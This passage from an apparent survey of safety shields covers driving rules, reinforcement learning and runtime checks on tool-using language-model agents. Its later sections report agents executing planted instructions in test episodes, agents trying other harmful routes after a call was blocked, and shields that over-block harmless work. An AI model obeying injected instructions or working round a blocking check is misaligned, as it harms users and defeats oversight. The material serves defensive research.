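The study also lists events that would break the assumptions. A car may roll backwards on an icy hill, brakes may overheat, a lorry may spill its cargo, or the car ahead may swerve and reveal a much slower one. Intel, which was running RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, funded the study, so this criticism did not come from opponents of the method.

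Covering all such events with one set of numbers would make the car nearly useless. Koopman and colleagues calculate that when both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres if both have good grip, but 695 metres if it is on ice and the front car is not. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "dry, flat road" and "icy hill", and proving a worst-case rule for each. The vehicle then has to work out which region it is in, and that judgement remains uncertain even though the rule for each region is proven.

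The same problem arises with people. A child might run out from behind any parked car, but Koopman and colleagues note that traffic would stop altogether if cars always drove as though a child were about to run out. In their scheme, when a ball rolls into the street, the car enters a region with a very low speed limit.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, automate the choice of conditions. Every two seconds, a model that interprets images labels the road surface as dry, wet or snowy, and also labels the weather and the light. A fixed table converts the labels into an estimate of tyre grip and visibility, from which the system calculates RSS limits for braking and steering. A faster controller drives within those limits, making 20 decisions a second without waiting for the image model. The system completed every trial in a driving simulator. However, the limits depend on accurate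 labels. The researchers took the categories from the conditions available in the simulator and added snow. There is no label for black ice, and if the model mistook it for a wet road, the safety proof would be valid for a wet road but would not cover the ice.

Official values now exist for some systems. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes several from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. They include a response time of 0.75 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the car itself and 7 m/s² for the other car. In the RSS formula, with no acceleration during the response, these values give a gap of about 20 metres at 20 m/s, half the distance in the earlier example. Both distances depend on assumptions about braking and response time. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a study of how to measure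 danger in car-following, tests 27 combinations of these assumptions and reports only conclusions that don't depend on any single combination.

The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must account for. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers.

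Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, add that vehicles which conform to the standard may still be unsafe together. They illustrate the problem with points on a plane that must stay within a set distance of each other, say one metre. Two newcomers can each stand one metre from an agreed reference point but on opposite sides, which puts them two metres apart. Similarly, if one manufacturer assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s² and another sells a car that brakes at 10 m/s², the first manufacturer's car can hit the second's even though each obeys its own rule. The shields for a line of cars in an earlier section avoided this because each relied only on what another shield guaranteed.

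### Estimating the probabilities from data

If a shield tolerates some risk, its model also needs probabilities, which engineers can estimate by trying actions and counting the results. Small samples can be badly misleading. If the wind diverts 5% of a drone's moves, there is a 36% chance that it diverts none of the first 20. A shield that relied on the observed frequency would then treat diversions as impossible and let the drone fly beside a building.

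*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimated probability with a range. After 20 moves without a diversion, its statistical method gives the probability of a diversion a range of 0 to 16.8% at 95% confidence. The shield allows only behaviour that would keep the total risk within the threshold even if an opponent chose the worst probabilities within the ranges. It does this with the kind of risk allowance that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduced for known models.

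All the ranges have to be right at once, so a larger model needs a higher confidence level for each one. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, the upper limit after 20 moves without a diversion rises from 16.8% to about 41%. More data narrows the ranges. After 1,000 moves with 50 diversions, the range for a single transition at 95% confidence is 3.7% to 6.5%. As the ranges narrow, the shield becomes less restrictive, and the paper proves that the best reward available under it approaches the best that any safe policy could earn.

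The researchers compared their shield with one built on single estimates, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. With small and moderate samples, the shield built on single estimates often fell short of the required level of safety, even when its agent earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. Each safety test used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, which is enough to expose a poor shield but not to confirm a very low risk, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shield than the tests are.

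Data alone cannot establish the first premise. Even 20,000 moves without a diversion do not prove that the wind can never divert the drone. The usual remedy, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses, is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, 368 moves that all end in the same cell are enough to exclude any other outcome at 95% confidence. If it is one in a million, the drone needs about 3.7 million moves. Such an assumption matters even more for a worst-case shield, which uses only the model's list of possible transitions. Without an assumption about what is impossible, the environment could move the drone anywhere at any time, and the safe set would be empty.

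The method also needs samples of dangerous actions, so the researchers collected them in a simulator.

### Learning the model while the agent trains

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate sampling stage. The agent collects the data as it trains, and the shield updates its estimates every 1,000 episodes. A person supplies the list of possible transitions, and the method estimates only their probabilities.

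A cautious shield blocks an action either because it is known to be risky or because it hasn't been tried often enough. When the shield is updated with data the agent collects, blocking an action for the second reason also prevents the agent from collecting data that might show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. This helps the shield improve, but training is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

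In one of the five simulated tasks, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the final policy earned a reward of 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A shield that knew the true probabilities reduced unsafe episodes to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. The adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes to 3.9%, but the reward was only 8.27. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and one with a higher reward, on which 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation. The agent took the higher-reward road without a shield and the safe road with the adaptive shield.

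Caution about the estimates did not always make the final policy safer. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another one, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, which gave the shield more data on that route. The shield's ranges for the route were therefore narrower, and the route looked safer than the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed.

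#### Safe sets from data

Both of these methods assume a finite number of states. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) work with continuous states in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. They look for a set of states where the agent, starting from any state in the set, can stay in it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a probabilistic, time-limited version of the safe set.

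The main assumption is that an engineer can describe every state and action by a short list of known features, and that each transition probability is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. Data from one part of the state space therefore helps predict what will happen in another. The method works backwards from step N, estimates the probability of staying in the set, and subtracts a margin for statistical error. If the estimate is 98% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the state counts as 96% safe.

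The resulting guarantee applies to a set that someone fixed before looking at the data. In practice, the method has to search for the set, and if it uses the same data for the search and the check, it will favour sets that look safe by luck. Similarly, if someone tosses 100 fair coins ten times each and picks the one with the most heads, that coin will look biased, and only new tosses can show that it is fair. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the version that repeatedly updates the shield during training as a practical template that needs a further argument before it can count as certified.

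#### A learned model with a proved backup

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine a learned model with a backup controller. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a margin of uncertainty with each prediction, and the margin grows where data is scarce. Before each action, the shield does the following:

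1. It predicts where the agent's action would lead and where the backup would then take the system over the next N steps.
2. It draws a region around each prediction that should contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99.999%.
3. It allows the action if every region avoids the bad states and the last one lies inside a set where the backup is known to be safe indefinitely.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

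The small risks add up over a run. With a limit of 0.01% per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 90%. The guarantee also requires the Gaussian process to be well calibrated, which it is not at the start. In the experiments, the agents had some violations early in training and none by the end.

The method does not need a full model of the system, but someone still has to supply the backup and the set of states in which the backup is safe. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli designed the backup from the simulator's own equations. The set in which they proved it safe was so small that the shield intervened at every step, leaving the learning agent no influence on the robot's actions. The robot stayed upright and scored exactly 1,000, the full bonus for surviving 1,000 steps, which suggests that it earned nothing for moving forward.

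The table compares the four methods. Each needs some information about the system that does not come from the data.

| Method | What people must supply | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | The possible transitions, or a minimum probability for them | Total risk stays within the threshold, at a chosen confidence |
| Adaptive shielding | The possible transitions | No cap on total risk, and random exploration bypasses the shield |
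| Data-driven safe sets | The features and a first safe set | N steps, for a set chosen independently of the data |
| Gaussian-process recovery | A backup, its safe set and limits on disturbances | A whole run, once the model is well calibrated |

### When no action passes

A shield computed from the safe set always leaves the agent an action if the five premises are true, so an empty list of allowed actions means that at least one premise is false. Handwritten rules and shields that tolerate risk can also run out of actions, as described earlier. In all these cases the shield still has to do something, because a moving car, for example, keeps moving even when no action passes.

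#### A fixed fallback

The simplest fallback is a fixed action such as braking. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. The proof that the response prevents a collision applies only if the response begins while the condition is still true.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when one cuts in 20 metres ahead of the other and then brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is half of what RSS requires. If the rear car responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop but has only 45, so it hits the front car at about 11 m/s. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 35 metres and stops in time. The 4 m/s² in the rule was the least braking the car could count on, and RSS allows it to brake harder. A fallback programmed to brake at exactly 4 m/s² would cause a crash that the car could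 have avoided.

A fixed fallback can also be wrong for the situation. Braking helps on an open road but not on a railway crossing.

#### The least risky action

The shield can instead compare the actions' risks with each other. If no action meets Brorholt and colleagues' 5% risk limit, their adaptive shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. This guarantees only that the agent takes close to the least risk it can at that step. If the safest action has a 30% risk, the shield also allows one with 31%. Early in training, the shield had so little data that most of the time every action seemed to exceed the limit.

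A worst-case model is a poor guide in this situation because it has no probabilities. On the delivery drone's grid, for example, the model rejects both moves from the dangerous cell 2A. But with a 5% chance of a diversion, flying north usually takes the drone to 2B, which is safe, while flying east always takes it to another dangerous cell. If the drone flies as safely as possible afterwards, its crash risk is about 0.0125% after flying north and 0.71% after flying east. A designer can use the worst-case rule to keep the drone out of 2A and still store the probabilities in case it ends up there.

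#### Repairing the rules during operation

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, have the software change the rules when reality contradicts an assumption. Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Its shield has two rules:

- If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step.
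- If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

The engineers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump would have to be both on and off, so no action passes. The software then repairs the rules in four steps:

1. It detects the violation and weakens the assumption so that it allows what just happened.
2. A solver checks whether the shield can still enforce both rules.
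3. If it cannot, the solver shows how the environment could force a violation, and the software uses this example to weaken a rule.
4. The solver computes a new shield.

In the example, the first rule becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump must be on". The new shield can guarantee both rules as long as the environment obeys the weaker assumption, but it no longer protects the mine from flooding while methane is present. Letting the pump run in methane would also have removed the conflict, but Georgescu and colleagues kept the methane rule because they considered an explosion the greater danger.

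They tested this on a simulated mine where the two hazards never coincided during training but could do so afterwards. An ordinary shield that let the agent take any action when none passed followed the rules throughout training, then broke them in every test episode. The shield with repair complied in every test episode and earned nearly the same reward, −765 compared with −747 for the ordinary shield. Both results are judged against the weakened rules, so full compliance does not mean that the mine stayed dry. A fixed controller that had the weakened rules from the beginning also complied every time but earned a lower reward, −1,018.

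The second test used the submarine game Seaquest. In the engineers' model, the submarine lost one unit of oxygen per step, but after training, the researchers doubled the loss once the supply fell to 48 units. The original shield let the submarine run out of oxygen in every test episode. The repaired shield prevented this every time without weakening any rule, although the average reward fell from 225 in training to 59.

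Repair worked here partly because the change came early enough. The deepest point is 92 positions down and the submarine rises four positions per step, so surfacing from there takes 23 steps and uses 46 units at the faster rate. If the change had come when the submarine was at the bottom with 40 units left, it would have run out before surfacing, whatever the new rules were.

Repair also extends the model only as far as the new observation requires. After the first fast step, the Seaquest model allowed a loss of one or two units. A loss of three would still have contradicted the model and required another repair.

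## Strict rules for language-model agents that use tools

A language model becomes an agent when software carries out some of its text output as commands. Each command, or tool call, names a tool such as "delete file" or "send email" and supplies its arguments. The software runs the call and returns a result, often as text, which the model reads before it chooses the next call. A shield can check each call before the software runs it, as a post-shield checks a car's next move.

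The shield's model is much harder to write for a language-model agent, though. The delivery drone had only a few moves, but this agent can write any text in an email. Part of the state exists only in words, such as a customer's agreement to a refund. Nobody can list everything a web service might do in response to a request. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a shield needs an environment model and a safety requirement to check against it, and that a language-model agent typically has neither. It still recommends shields where people can specify the unsafe actions in advance, as with irreversible tool calls and access permissions.

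### Safe by default or unsafe by default

Because the model leaves so much out, agents will often propose calls that no rule covers. Many rule sets allow these calls. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a record of an agent's actions as unsafe if a rule matches any of its events, and as safe otherwise. The worst-case rule instead treats a call as unsafe until someone has established that none of its possible outcomes leads to unavoidable harm.

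One of Ma and colleagues' example rules blocks destructive file operations unless they target temporary files. Suppose an agent must free up disk space, and the bad state is the permanent loss of any file that isn't temporary. The table compares this rule with a worst-case check.

| Proposed call | Safe unless a rule forbids it | Unsafe unless established as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a log file in the temporary folder | Allowed | Allowed |
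| Delete the only copy of a thesis | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete photos that have a verified backup | Blocked | Allowed |
| Run a new clean-up tool that no rule mentions | Allowed | Blocked |

The worst-case check is less strict with the photos because it depends on the result of the call as well as the type of command. If the agent later tried to delete the backup, the shield would block that call, since the backup would then be the only copy. The defaults also differ for the new clean-up tool. It may be harmless, but the worst-case check blocks it until someone lists what it can do.

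The worst-case rule also requires that the agent can stay safe afterwards. This is often easier for a software agent than for a car, because a software agent can usually stop and hand over to a person. If stopping is always harmless, every state that isn't bad is in the safe set, and the shield only has to check the possible outcomes of the next call. But stopping can do harm, for example by losing the thesis if the agent has moved it to a folder that the computer empties every night.

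Some recent systems block tool calls by default. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), one rule denies an action unless the user's request authorizes that type of effect. *Sapien* (2026) runs a call only if a policy for the current task permits it. A language model writes that policy, so the safety of a permitted call depends on the model's judgement.

A single rule set can mix the two defaults. The rule language in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has "forbidden" rules, which block a call while a condition holds, and "precondition" rules, which block a call until a condition holds. If the shield doesn't know whether a file has a backup, a "forbidden" rule against deleting files known to have no backup allows the deletion, while a "precondition" rule that requires a confirmed backup blocks it.

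Blocking by default can also stop the agent from doing anything. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated. Their software checks for such defects before anyone uses the rules. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

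With the checked rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The total number of state-changing calls also fell, from 353 to 116.

### Listing what a call can do

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closest to a worst-case rule for these agents. Its method replaces the full transcript with a few yes/no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected folder. Engineers choose these facts and list the possible outcomes of every type of tool call in every state. The method estimates the probabilities of these outcomes from logs.

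The result is a limit on risk, not certainty. For each combination of state and call, the method calculates a margin of error from n logged examples:

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

k is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of combinations, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one estimate falls outside its margin. The method then assumes the worst outcome's probability could exceed its frequency in the logs by up to β/2.

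Suppose a delete call has two listed outcomes, one of them harmful, and there are 100 combinations in total. With δ at 5%, even 1,000 harmless examples leave a possible risk of 6.4% per call. Reducing this to 0.64% takes 100,000 harmless examples.

If the logs contain fewer examples than the engineers specified in advance, the method ignores the observed frequencies and allows any listed outcome to have any probability. A harmful outcome could then be certain, so the shield has to treat the call as the worst-case rule would. As in any worst-case model, the list must include every possible outcome, though it may also include impossible ones. The guarantee also requires the chosen facts to capture everything in the transcript that affects what the call will do.

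The limit applies to every agent that obeys the shield, so a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation. Seven agents, six of them built on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes in a test file system. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

### False alarms

Hand-written rules can be too strict in one setting and too lax in another. Ma and colleagues tested expert-written rules on agents that run code and on simulated household robots. For the code agents, the rules flagged 31 harmless runs and missed one unsafe run. For the robots, the rules flagged no harmless runs but missed 35 of 52 unsafe ones.

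AutoSpec revises the rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A solver finds facts that separate the missed unsafe runs from the false alarms. The software then tries small edits, such as an exception for temporary files, keeps the one that most improves the rules, and repeats. The revised rules made two mistakes on the code runs, both false alarms, and seven on the robot runs, including three missed unsafe runs.

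The paper describes these as results on runs set aside for testing, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so they may include runs that AutoSpec learned from. By default, a new kind of harm still counts as safe until someone labels an example and AutoSpec finds a rule for it.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025) say they did not make the rules in *SHIELDAGENT* absolute because blocking an action for every violation would cause too many false alarms. Their system uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, and some of these rules are inaccurate or matter less for certain actions. They therefore learn a weight for each rule, much as probabilistic logic shields attach probabilities to theirs.

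The shield compares the probability its rules assign to taking the action with the probability they assign to not taking it. If the action breaks one rule of weight θ and doing nothing breaks none, the probability of taking the action is 1/(1 + e^θ), where θ is infinite for an absolute rule. With a weight of 0.1, the probabilities are 47.5% and 52.5%, so a shield that tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points would allow the action. With a weight of 2, they are 12% and 88%, so the same shield would block it.

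In tests on web agents under two kinds of manipulation, a system that raised an alarm whenever a language model judged any rule broken had false-alarm rates of 18.1% and 15.0%. ShieldAgent's rates were 5.6% and 4.0%, and it was more accurate overall. The two systems differ in more than their weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Still, false alarms add up under absolute rules. If a shield checks 20 rules, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly block about 18% of harmless actions.

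### What a shield can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out the theoretical limits for an assistant that sends emails and payments under three rules:

- It must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never send the same recipient more than a fixed amount in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

The payment limit requires the shield to keep a running total for each recipient and day, and the permission rule requires it to remember one fact. The email rule, however, requires a person or program to judge whether a text contains personal information.

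Ray proves that, if every such judgement is correct, a shield can enforce a rule without ever interfering with compliant behaviour exactly when the rule is a safety property and the shield has enough memory to recognize every violation. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. A shield that allows the payment cannot undo it if the confirmation never comes, and a shield that blocks the payment may be stopping an agent that would have confirmed it.

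#### When nobody can analyse the rules

Before using a set of rules, an engineer might want to know whether it can ever block anything. For some rule languages, this question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every set of rules. Ray shows that two counters are enough to make it undecidable if the rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so a general method for answering the question could also determine whether any program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

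The question can be decidable even with unlimited data, such as any number of recipients, provided the counters only go up, the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and the rules treat each recipient separately. With a limit of 100 euros, for example, the analysis needs to distinguish only the whole-euro totals from 0 to 100 and "over the limit". It also needs to consider only one recipient, since the same rule applies to all of them. Rules that compare counters with each other can make the question undecidable again, because the difference between two rising totals can go down.

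Undecidability limits the analysis of rules in advance, not their enforcement. A shield can still update its counters and check the next call.

#### When the judge makes mistakes

A language model that checks emails for personal information will sometimes be wrong. A stricter threshold on its scores misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails, and any other rule based on the same scores has the same trade-off. Missed violations also add up over a task, as small perception errors do over a robot's run.

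Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which represented violations, and used a form of conformal prediction to set each judge's threshold so that it would miss at most 5% of violations. Every threshold blocked all the instructions, probably because the sample was too small. Half of the 35 violations is only 17 or 18 examples, and this kind of guarantee needs at least 19 for a 5% target, however good the judge is. With a 10% target, one judge missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

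In a separate test, Ray ran a small language-model agent for 949 episodes with and without a shield. Without a shield, the agent carried out a planted instruction in 45 episodes. The strictest shield blocked 78% of calls and reduced that number to 4, but the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient shield blocked 12% of calls and reduced the number to 30, which was not a statistically significant change.

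In paired runs of the same tasks with and without the shield, a few harmful outcomes occurred only with the shield, because the agent reacted to a blocked call by trying something else. Recordings of an unshielded agent are therefore not enough to fully predict how a shield will perform.

### Required steps before a tool call

Company manuals often require steps in a particular order. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that enforces such procedures. In the paper's example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before any booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. It allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

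A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. MENTOR handles the task as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train. The shield blocks the call and suggests checking the distance.
2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 kilometres, so flights are allowed.
3. The agent tries to book business class. The shield blocks this and suggests the same flight in economy.
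4. The agent books economy. Only now may it declare the task finished.

The check on each tool call is deterministic, so the same recorded facts always give the same verdict. MENTOR expresses the required order of steps in temporal logic and turns it into a game between the agent and its environment, much as the shields for drones and water tanks do. A solver checks each call's arguments, such as the travel class, and finds permitted values when the agent proposes a forbidden one.

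Before the shield is in use, language models translate the manual into formal rules and test the translation on examples, but nothing proves that it is correct. During the task, another model, the labeller, turns the user's request and any free-text results into facts that the rules can use. If the labeller gave no label to a 300-kilometre distance, the ban on short flights would not apply, because the rule forbids flights only when the distance is known to be short. A rule that treated flights as unsafe by default would allow them only when the distance is known to be at least 500 kilometres.

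Anand and colleagues count a call as safe if some compliant way to finish the task still exists. Taken literally, this is weaker than the worst-case rule, which would require a way to finish whatever the tools return. An agent making a booking could not meet that requirement if the airline might refuse every request. The shield also stops requiring unfinished steps after a set number of calls, 25 in the main tests, so it does not guarantee that the agent completes them.

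#### Results

The table shows the chance that an agent completes a task correctly in all five runs, for two small commercial models on four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

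The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Weaker models improved more. On banking tasks from another benchmark, Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%, while the stronger Qwen3.6 went from 82% to 90%.

Part of the benefit comes from the suggestions. In one airline task, a guard that used a language model to judge an agent's calls blocked all 50 of them, including harmless searches, and suggested no alternatives.

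The results depend heavily on the labeller. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the agent Qwen3 had an 80% chance of passing three runs out of three with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but only 2% to 7% with open-weight models not trained for labelling. With a small open-weight model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the chance was 68%. Without any shield, the agent had a 33% chance of passing five runs out of five, so a shield with a poor labeller was worse than no shield. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference.

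### When the task has to fail

Sometimes an agent cannot finish a task without breaking a rule. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues studied this in a simulated medical evacuation (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026). A planner had to choose a facility for an urgent casualty and send the patient's record there. Rules limited which facilities could receive a record and required authority to release it. The shield tried each tool call on a copy of the simulated world and carried it out only if the result complied with the rules.

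The planner was a fixed program rather than a language model, so the shield was the only difference between the runs. The planner looked for the fastest evacuation and had no information about the release rules. After a refusal, it tried another facility or requested the missing authority, depending on the reason given.

| Result over 400 episodes | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
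| Reached a violating state | 77.0% | 0% |
| Delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The shield blocked at least one call in 308 episodes. The planner then found a compliant solution in 248 of them and gave up in the other 60. Recovery took a median of only two extra tool calls.

Kekatos and colleagues report that 79 episodes had no compliant route, so a correct shield had to let the task fail. The planner abandoned 19 fewer episodes than that. Some of the simulated records contained no protected information, so the release rules probably didn't apply in the other 19 episodes. Either way, deliveries fell because the shield correctly enforced the rules, and a higher completion rate would have required breaking them.

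The shield also uses a list of cue words to detect sensitive content in free text, and it treats a match as only a presumed violation. In the normal setting, it refers such cases to a human operator, while in the precautionary setting it refuses them. On nine hand-written sequences that broke the rules, the normal setting refused eight and referred one, and the precautionary setting refused all nine. Neither setting blocked any of nine harmless sequences. Text without a match counts as acceptable even in the precautionary setting.

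A smaller test used a real language model, with 12 episodes in each condition. When its input contained a planted instruction, the model reached the prohibited state in six episodes without the shield and in none with it. With so few episodes, the true rate with the shield could be as high as 24%. Without a planted instruction, the unshielded model broke the rules only once in 12 episodes, but the shield blocked an average of 4.6 calls per episode.
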